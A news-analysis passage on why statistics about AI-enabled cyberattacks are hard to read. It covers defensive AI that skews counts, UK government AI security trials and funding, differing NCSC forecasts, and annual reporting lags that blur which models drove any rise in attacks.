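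Defenders also use AI, which can hide an increase in attempted attacks. If attackers make 50% more attempts and better defences stop a third of those that would otherwise have succeeded, the number of victims stays the same. Better detection can also make break-ins seem more common when they aren't. If AI helps organisations notice 60% of break-ins instead of 40%, the number of known break-ins rises by half even if the real number hasn't changed.

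The British government tried out AI on its own live systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. It has also set aside £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. If the network works, fewer attacks in Britain could succeed even as more are recorded.

In September Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, argued that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But in its annual report in November, the agency predicted that defenders would keep a structural advantage, since they own their systems and can monitor and change them. Both could be right if defenders have the better position but take longer to use it. Attacks would then rise for a while before falling, and a count made during the rise would overstate the long-term danger of AI.

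Many official bodies and insurers report only once a year, so complete figures on losses in 2026 will mostly appear in 2027. By then, open models may have caught up with those that solved AISI's hardest range. Attacks made with GLM-5.3 in late 2026 could come to light at the same time as new attacks made with much stronger models, and it will be difficult to tell how much each model contributed to any rise in attacks.
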